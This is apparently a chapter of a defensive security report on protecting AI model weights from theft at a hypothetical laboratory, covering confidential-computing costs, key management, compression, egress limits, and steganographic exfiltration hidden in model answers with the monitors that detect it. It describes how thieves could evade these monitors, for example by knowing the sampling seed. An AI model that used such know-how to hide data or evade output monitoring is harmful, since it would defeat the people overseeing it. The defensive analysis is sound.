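The loader changes every two weeks, but training engineers may change their code several times a day, so two careful reviewers couldn't keep up. It would be better to put a small, rarely changing program between the training code and the outside world. The program would hold the keys, encrypt every checkpoint, and let out only a short list of readable numbers, such as the model's error rate and the temperature of the chips. If this worked, most of the 40 engineers could no longer take the weights without help, though a patient one could still hide small amounts of data in the permitted numbers.

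### Measured costs of confidential training

The earliest study of training on several protected accelerators made the idea look hopeless. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, examined a common method in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs must then combine their gradients so that their copies stay identical. They usually do this in a ring. With *n* GPUs, each passes pieces to its neighbour *n* − 1 times to add them up, then *n* − 1 times to share the totals. If the links are encrypted, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at every step. With *k* of these exchanges per round of training, the number of operations is:

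4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, required 142 gradient exchanges per training round, so each of the four GPUs performed 1,704 operations. A round took 41.6 times as long as it did without protection. The average slowdown across six models was 8.68 times. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown to 3.03 times, because each operation adds a delay that hardly depends on its size.

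These figures are too pessimistic for current hardware. NVIDIA had not released drivers for training on several protected GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption in software. Their emulation closely matched a real H100 for language models, but they made that comparison on a single GPU, so it didn't test the emulated links between GPUs. Each GPU also processed only one GPT-2 example at a time, which left very little computation to overlap with the delays.

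Two groups outside NVIDIA have since measured performance on real hardware. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned public models on eight B300s and on eight H200s from the previous generation. They report the slowdown as lost throughput, so a loss of 21%, for example, means the same work takes 27% longer.

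| Test | Hardware | Workload | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Training a 41-billion-parameter standard model, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Full fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | 27% |
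| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Adapter fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Full fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Adapter fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B | 48% |

The tests used different models and software, so the gap between 13% and 27% may have little to do with the chips. Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once with protection and once without. Their 8-bit result on the B200s is also odd, since that run was slightly slower than the 16-bit one even without protection. Both groups have some commercial interest in the results, since Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential hosting, and Asad and Grunseid work for a firm called Confidential.ai.

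Both groups agree that the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed and that communication causes the delay. Adapter fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, has the highest percentage delays because it involves less arithmetic per step but nearly as much communication. An adapter job is much smaller than a full training run, though, so these percentages matter less than they seem to.

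NVIDIA measured its figure of up to 98% of normal performance while serving one model on B300s, not during training, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA's results for that model show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%.

If an overhead of 11 to 27% applied to a whole frontier training run, it would add roughly $9 million to $21 million to the $78 million reported for GPT-4. Alternatively, a 100-day run would take 111 to 127 days on the same machines, a delay that might matter more than the money to a laboratory racing its competitors.

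Engineers would also lose some of their measurement tools. Google DeepMind expected enclaves to make training harder to debug, and Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's usual timer for GPU work could return negative durations in protected mode, where NVIDIA restricts precise timing and performance counters. As a result, software that times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest chooses badly unless someone changes it to use another clock.

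### What encrypted links change

The links between Hopper GPUs, such as the H200, are unencrypted. This matters more for training than for serving, because both weights and gradients cross the links in large quantities. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data, but adds that an attacker may struggle to get equipment that can read the links because their design is proprietary. In the invented laboratory, the 25 data-centre technicians would be best placed to try such an attack.

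Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and B300, encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* claims that dedicated circuits do this at close to full speed. Independent measurements roughly support the claim. Asad and Grunseid found that protection reduced bandwidth for direct copies between B200s by 11 to 18%. Verma and Drean measured a loss of 11% on B300s and 6% on H200s, which don't encrypt these connections.

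The two groups disagree about why training slows down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs and call it a hardware limit that software can't remove. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer in protected mode on B300s, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on H200s. They conclude that most of the delay is a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's firmware. Their H200 results are hard to reconcile with Asad and Grunseid's explanation, because full fine-tuning took 22% longer even though the links were not encrypted. If Verma and Drean are right, a laboratory can reduce the slowdown by giving each GPU more work between exchanges, and encrypting the links closes a security gap while adding very little time.

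Normally, the switch that connects the GPUs can add up their gradients as they pass through. Blackwell's protected mode loses this useful feature because it treats the switch as untrusted. The switch receives only encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the addition themselves.

All of these tests used a single server. A frontier model trains on thousands of accelerators in many servers, and nobody has published a measurement of confidential training at that scale. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode stops network cards from reading an accelerator's memory directly, as they ordinarily do, so the data has to pass through the processor at each end. They measured transfer speeds of about 10 gigabytes per second between processor and GPU in protected mode. At that speed, a gigabyte that crosses a fast network in 0.02 seconds would take about 0.1 seconds to leave the first GPU and another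 0.1 seconds to enter the second. A laboratory could keep most training traffic within a server, but the overhead for a frontier run could still be well above 27%.

Newer hardware may fix this slowdown. The TDISP standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data directly, but it was not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which joins 72 GPUs in one protected area, should also reduce how often data has to take the slow route. NVIDIA promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" for that generation, but neither independent test included the hardware.

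Protection would also slow weight transfers in reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. One group of machines generates many answers while another adjusts the weights to favour the better ones and repeatedly sends the new weights to the first group. If 16 GPUs hold the model, each has to load 125 gigabytes every time, which takes about 2 seconds without protection. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured with protection, 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, it would take 12 to 36 seconds. Protection slows answer generation much less. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of serving, it reduced throughput by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard software.

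### Fine-tuned versions and adapters

A full fine-tune can change every weight in a model. It produces another complete two-terabyte model with nearly all of the original's abilities and some new ones. If a product team keeps a plaintext copy tuned to answer customers' questions, a thief can steal that copy instead of the model in the enclave and train it for something else.

A low-rank adapter is far smaller. It leaves the original weights alone and stores only a correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix *W*, a square grid of numbers, is the product of two thin matrices:

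*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, it holds about 268 million values. In an adapter of rank 16, *B* is 16,384 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 16,384, so together they hold 524,288 values, or 1/512 as many as *W*. At this ratio, an adapter that corrected every weight in the hypothetical laboratory's model would take up about four gigabytes.

An adapter is of little use without its base model, since it contains only the changes. It would still be worth stealing if the thief expected to get the base model later, or if the laboratory had trained it on confidential data. Replacing the ten full fine-tunes with adapters would cut 20 terabytes of complete models to about 40 gigabytes of changes, and the base model could stay in its enclave. Some teams may still need a full fine-tune because adapters don't learn enough for their purposes.

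Engineers often merge an adapter into the base model to make it run faster, which produces another complete copy of the weights. Anyone who has both the merged model and the adapter can subtract the adapter to recover the base model, apart from small rounding errors. The merged model therefore needs the same protection as the base model, even though the adapter looked harmless on its own.

The laboratory should also be careful about letting adapters leave the enclave unencrypted. A dishonest researcher could write a program that fills the adapter file with pieces of the base model. Each file could hold 1/512 of the weights, so RAND's suggested limit of 1% of the weights' size per year would allow only five such files. Letting adapters leave only in encrypted form and run only in an enclave prevents this kind of theft.

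### A key and a record for every version

If every version has its own data key, someone who obtains one key can decrypt only that version. That protection is limited, because a checkpoint from the last day of training is practically the same model as one from two hours earlier. Separate keys are more useful for controlling who can use each version and for deleting versions one at a time.

The KMS also has to wrap these data keys with a separate wrapping key for each version, or at least for each group of versions with the same rules, because the release policy applies to the wrapping key. If all the data keys share one wrapping key, anyone who can unwrap the data key for a minor test version can also unwrap the one for the released model.

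The KMS's list of keys can then double as an inventory of versions. In the invented laboratory, an enclave that creates a new version could go through these steps:

1. It asks the KMS for a new key and names the version or versions it started from.
2. The KMS records these parents, the date, the purpose and a date for deletion.
3. The KMS copies the parents' release policy to the new key. If there are several parents, every restriction on any of them applies.
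4. The enclave encrypts the new version and writes it to storage.

Each new version inherits the rules, so nobody has to remember to protect it. Otherwise, a researcher might label a fine-tuned model "support assistant v3" and store it under the loose rules for ordinary software, even though it contains nearly all the knowledge in the original model. A team with good reason to loosen the rules for a particular version can ask the officers, whose approval requires the same quorum as any other policy change.

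Recording each version's parents also helps when the laboratory reassesses a model's risks. Suppose evaluators discover six weeks after release that a model gives useful help with biological weapons. The laboratory would want to tighten access to every version with the same ability. It could use the records to find the earlier checkpoints and later fine-tunes, rather than having to ask each team which versions they had kept.

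The inventory covers only versions that came out of an enclave, so it won't include a plaintext copy made on a training machine before the laboratory introduced the system. The laboratory can search its storage for very large files that have no matching key, but that search won't find a copy on a drive in an employee's desk.

### Deletion by destroying keys

The laboratory doesn't need all 30 checkpoints once it has released the model. Overwriting all 604 terabytes in storage at ten gigabytes per second would take about 17 hours and would miss any copy that nobody remembered. If the files are encrypted, the laboratory can instead destroy their keys, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including backups at the storage company.

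To delete a checkpoint by destroying a key, the officers have to destroy the wrapping key inside the KMS. Deleting the wrapped data key from the laboratory's own storage achieves little, because that key is normally stored beside the encrypted file, so the backups probably contain a copy that the KMS can still unwrap. If all the versions share a wrapping key, the officers can't delete a single checkpoint this way without losing the others, which is another reason to give each version its own.

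Even then, several things can survive:

- An enclave that is already running still has the data key in its memory, so the laboratory must shut down every enclave that was using the version.
- Anyone who copied the data key earlier can still decrypt the files, and so can the holders of any recovery key.
- Destroying a key does nothing to plaintext copies.
- Later versions keep what they learned from the one that the laboratory deleted.

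Nobody can prove that there are no other copies of a 32-byte data key. The laboratory can be more confident if the key has never left an enclave and the KMS logs show every use of the wrapping key. It should be much less confident if engineers once tested the system with a key saved in an ordinary file.

A saboteur could also exploit fast deletion. During training, an employee who destroyed the keys to the ten latest checkpoints would set the laboratory back by up to five days if the machines stopped before saving another, and destroying all the keys could erase the whole run. Nobody can restore a destroyed key, so the laboratory should require a quorum to approve its destruction and a wait of several days after approval. During the wait, the KMS can block access to the key, which makes the version unusable while still allowing the officers to cancel the destruction.

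## Compressed copies and limits on outgoing data

The invented laboratory's inventory of 92 files leaves out versions smaller than the released model. Engineers make these versions to reduce memory use and running costs. Smaller files are also easier to steal because they take less time to copy.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The laboratory's model takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, one terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4. Pruning deletes weights, or whole parts of the network, that contribute little to the model's answers. Distillation trains a smaller model, with its own weights, to imitate the larger one's answers.

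### How much ability a smaller file keeps

Quantising to 8 bits usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly. In tests of small models, *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that several 8-bit methods kept accuracy within 2.5% of the full-precision level in most cases. At 4 bits, the losses varied more with the method and the task, and larger models generally lost less.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested larger models on finding information in patients' records. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-70B scored about three percentage points lower and needed 53.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 148.2. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters did almost as well at 4 bits as at 16. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that compression reduces performance more on hard reasoning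 than on general knowledge. On hard reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter model mostly lost less than four points at 4 bits, but losses grew at 3 bits.

Below 4 bits, the result of compression depends on how much work the thief will do afterwards. Ordinary quantisation has to leave a model that runs efficiently straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

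| Model | Test | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Patient records | 95.3% | 92.1% at 4 bits |
| Qwen3-30B | Patient records | 95.1% | 94.1% at 4 bits |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Data engineering | 81.3% | 80.0% at 4 bits |
| Qwen2-7B | MMLU | 70.5% | 65.5% at 3 bits, 48.5% at 1.5 bits |
| Qwen2-1.5B | MMLU | 56.5% | 54.9% at 1.15 bits, 48.4% at 0.58 bits |

The 7B model fared worse than the smaller one partly because it got a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70B model might shrink 160-fold, but for that claim they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test what the model could still do.

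A weak copy can also make up for lost accuracy by trying several times. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a one-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model several attempts at each programming problem, and software picked an answer that passed some visible tests. With two to four attempts, the copy matched the original's single-attempt accuracy while using less than a tenth of the memory. This works when a computer can check the answers, a check that someone who wanted help with a laboratory experiment would not have.

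*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the number of bits alone doesn't determine how well a compressed model performs. On the patient records, Llama-3.1-70B scored only 65.1% at 8 bits, far below its score at 4 bits. A low score like this may only mean that the conversion method suited the model poorly, and a thief with the original weights could try another.

All of these models are much smaller than the invented laboratory's trillion-parameter model. If larger models tolerate compression better, the laboratory's model should lose less than these did.

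### The same protection, or less

A 4-bit copy of the laboratory's model is a quarter of the size and would probably do nearly everything the original does, including anything dangerous. It should therefore have the original's release policy, which it will get automatically if the KMS copies each model's rules to new versions derived from it.

One argument for tiered protection is that enclaves, approvals and tight limits slow people down, and staff may stop taking them seriously if a laboratory applies them to every small model. Some distilled models are also made to run on customers' own devices, where the laboratory can't keep the weights secret for long anyway. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a tiered design with the strictest limits on outgoing data for the most capable models. Those models would send only very short answers to a less capable model, which would write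 the full text for the user.

It makes sense to protect each version of a model according to its ability, but file size and bits per weight are poor guides to ability. The laboratory could relax the rules for a version only after evaluators had tested it on the dangerous tasks that concerned them in the original. They would have to test it as a thief would use it, with repeated attempts and some further training to restore lost ability. A distilled model might prove weak enough for looser rules, but a 4-bit copy of a dangerous model probably wouldn't.

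If a distilled model fails that test, it may need tighter limits than the original. A distilled model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each would be only 50 gigabytes, so a limit that delays theft of the original for months would delay theft of the distilled model for days. RAND acknowledges that limiting output may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous.

### How long a theft takes

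An egress limit caps how much data may leave the environment where the weights are held. It is one of the few controls that still apply to an employee who has permission to read the weights, because it doesn't depend on who she is or why she logged in. At a constant speed, copying the laboratory's model would take:

| Speed | Original, 2 TB | 4-bit copy, 0.5 TB | One-bit copy, 0.125 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
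| 125 MB/s (a one-gigabit link) | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 13.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 KB/s | 231 days | 58 days | 14 days |
| 3.2 KB/s | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft. Suppose the security team has a 5% chance each day of spotting and stopping it. At 100 KB/s, a thief sending the original two-terabyte file has about a 1 in 140,000 chance of finishing. That chance rises to 5% with the 4-bit copy and 48% with the 1-bit copy. A limit based on the size of the original would therefore give much less protection than expected.

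RAND therefore advises companies to assume a thief will take 4-bit weights, and then add a large safety margin. It suggests treating the model as at least ten times smaller than its actual size, and preferably smaller still. RAND also warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

An egress limit makes each person who can reach the weights less likely to steal them successfully, though it doesn't reduce the number of people with access. If all 65 people on the laboratory's earlier list had to send a 4-bit copy over the network at 100 KB/s, the yearly risk of a completed theft would fall from 6.3% to about 0.3%. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card, and Brown and colleagues exclude thieves with physical access from their analysis.

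### What has to leave anyway

The laboratory can't set the limit at 100 KB/s for its public service, because it also has to send answers to customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. If the laboratory has 10 million such users, it sends out 300 gigabytes a day, an average of 3.5 MB/s. Traffic at the busiest hour might be three times the average, so the limit has to be about 10 MB/s. A thief could use the capacity that customers leave idle, which averages 6.5 MB/s, to copy the 4-bit version in about 21 hours.

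Dividing the limit among the laboratory's 200 servers would give each one 50 KB/s, so a thief who controlled a single server would need 116 days to send the 4-bit copy. But a cluster administrator might be able to run a program on all 200, with each server sending a different piece, and the theft would again take less than a day.

Logs and backups can need more outgoing bandwidth than customer traffic does. Sending one terabyte of logs a day to an outside monitoring company averages 11.6 MB/s. Sending one 14-terabyte training checkpoint to the outside storage company within a day requires 162 MB/s, which is fast enough to transfer the 4-bit copy in 51 minutes. The laboratory can keep detailed logs inside the protected environment and send out only summaries. Backups could go to a second site under the same controls, over a separate link that accepts only files the enclave has encrypted.

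Compressing customers' answers would also allow a lower limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that ordinary text compresses extremely well and weights are generally harder to compress, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. If the laboratory compressed this text tenfold, its daily output would fall from 300 gigabytes to 30.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers going further by capping the total data that a model's servers send over its lifetime. If that total were smaller than the model, nobody could copy the whole model over the network, even with full control of the servers. This would not work for the invented laboratory, whose popular service sends about 11 terabytes a year even after compression, 22 times the size of the 4-bit copy. But a thief who wanted that copy within a month would have to use more than 56% of the compressed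 traffic, and customers would notice. If the traffic were not compressed, he would need less than 6%.

Research machines have no customers, so their limit can be far lower. For its third security level, RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need almost 42 years to take the 4-bit copy. Fifty researchers working together, or an intruder who had hijacked all their accounts, could take it in ten months. Their quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the laboratory's model, while RAND's other example limits total output to less than 1%. The laboratory therefore needs a joint limit as well as individual quotas.

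### The dispute over whether limits work

RAND's experts disagreed about how much limiting output would burden researchers and whether it works. Some called it an incredibly useful way to prevent theft, while others said it was ineffective. RAND doesn't report the arguments for either view, but it included output limits in its benchmarks.

Much of the disagreement about limits on outgoing data may come from people picturing different systems. In a research environment where people mostly take out charts and test scores, a limit of one gigabyte a month is more than they need and makes stealing weights over the network impractically slow. The sceptics' case is stronger for a public service that sends out images, speech and video, because it must send so much data that a limit on the total hardly delays a thief.

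RAND's fourth level nevertheless limits outgoing data on every connection, including those that serve customers. RAND's example limit is 5% of the model's size per year, which for the laboratory's model is 100 gigabytes a year, or 3.2 KB/s. The laboratory's customers use 100 gigabytes in eight hours, so under this limit it could serve only a small fraction of them. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

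Anthropic had put preliminary egress controls in place by May 2025, and described them as more unusual and experimental than most of its other protections. To set them up, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect attacks. In the long term, it aims for a limit so low that an intruder who has compromised much of the system would still find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Anthropic expects that it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and regards the limits as preparation for that.

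Anthropic hasn't published its limits on outgoing data, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. In its announcement, the company promised further work on both these egress controls and defenses against more sophisticated insiders. The controls also help against insiders, because a low limit slows theft by the employees with access whom Anthropic's security standard leaves out of scope.

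### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a serving machine can hide the weights in answers that look normal to anyone who reads them, so he doesn't need a separate connection. Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. With their upper estimates for a text service, their formula gives about 6,000 days for the uncompressed model and 188 days after 32-fold compression. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, as they assume, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%.

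If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes less than four days. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping the servers that hold the language model's weights physically separate from those that send images and audio to users. The estimates are rough, and few thieves could repair a model of that size after compressing it so severely.

The defender can also check the answers. A language model picks each word partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick almost the same words, so unexplained differences suggest tampering. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reported that such checks could reduce the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% on a 30-billion-parameter model. In the paper's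 example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Tiny rounding errors cause honest servers to produce differences too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one difference in 41% to 87% of harmless answers, depending on the model. They turned the earlier study's rule into an alarm that sounded at the first word the rule classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every harmless series of 250 answers and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. The earlier study hadn't specified how to combine evidence over time, so these results apply to only one way of using its rule.

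Their own monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. It raised no false alarms in the tests and caught the simpler attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. When the thief knew the seed, the monitor always caught him on one model if he hid 0.026 bits per token, but on another it never caught him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits. Insiders who run the servers may well know the seed, so the laboratory should keep it from as many of them as possible.

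At 0.030 bits per token, a thief who controlled every server would need almost five years to steal the 4-bit copy, assuming the laboratory's 300 gigabytes of daily text contain 75 billion tokens. The 32-byte data key, however, would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,400 words of answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that small secrets could still be stolen through such slow leaks.

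Someone who stole the key this way would still need the encrypted file, which he couldn't shrink without decrypting it first. At 100 KB/s, he would need 231 days to copy all two terabytes. If the laboratory also stores a 4-bit version encrypted under the same key, he could copy that in 58 days. The egress limit should therefore cover the storage system as well as the servers, even though the stored files are encrypted.

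Brown and colleagues also tested ways to change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but this failed when an attacker put the weights back into a standard order. Watermarks worked better, with a hidden 128-bit label that took a tenth of a second to add and survived moderate further training. The label can record which server a copy came from and when, so a laboratory that found its model online could narrow down who had access to that copy. Nobody tested the watermark against a thief who was trying to remove it.

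### Who can raise the limit, and who can read the traffic

Suppose six network engineers at the invented laboratory can change the egress limit. They have no access to the weights, so none of them could copy the model alone. But any of them could raise a dishonest researcher's limit from 100 KB/s to the full speed of a one-gigabit link. She could then steal a 4-bit copy in about an hour instead of 58 days. The laboratory should require a quorum and a delay for any increase in the limit, as it does for changes to the release policy.

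The limit also has to be enforced outside the machines that hold the weights, or those machines' administrators could switch it off. RAND's fourth level enforces it in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more data. Nobody can raise that limit remotely, but a data-centre technician could replace the cable, so the guards and cameras have to protect the cable too.

Legitimate exceptions weaken a limit on outgoing data. When the laboratory opens a new data centre, it has to move at least two terabytes at once, and a thief who knows the date can hide his own transfer in the traffic. The laboratory can avoid raising the limit by sending the encrypted file on a drive and releasing the key only to an enclave at the new site.

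Enclaves make outgoing data harder to inspect. On an ordinary server, the security team can read the data and check that it looks like answers to customers. An enclave that protects customers' privacy encrypts each answer before it leaves, so even the laboratory's administrators can't read it. The security team can still count the bytes and enforce the limit on outgoing data, but it can't distinguish an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model.

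The laboratory can move the inspection into a second, small enclave that every answer must pass through before encryption. A program there would check the format, compress the text and count how much data each user receives. The trusted server that regenerates answers to look for hidden data also needs an enclave, because it holds another full copy of the weights. Both programs need people to write, review and build them. Anyone who could secretly change the answer-checking program could use it to copy the weights out, so its authors belong on the laboratory's list of people who could obtain the weights.
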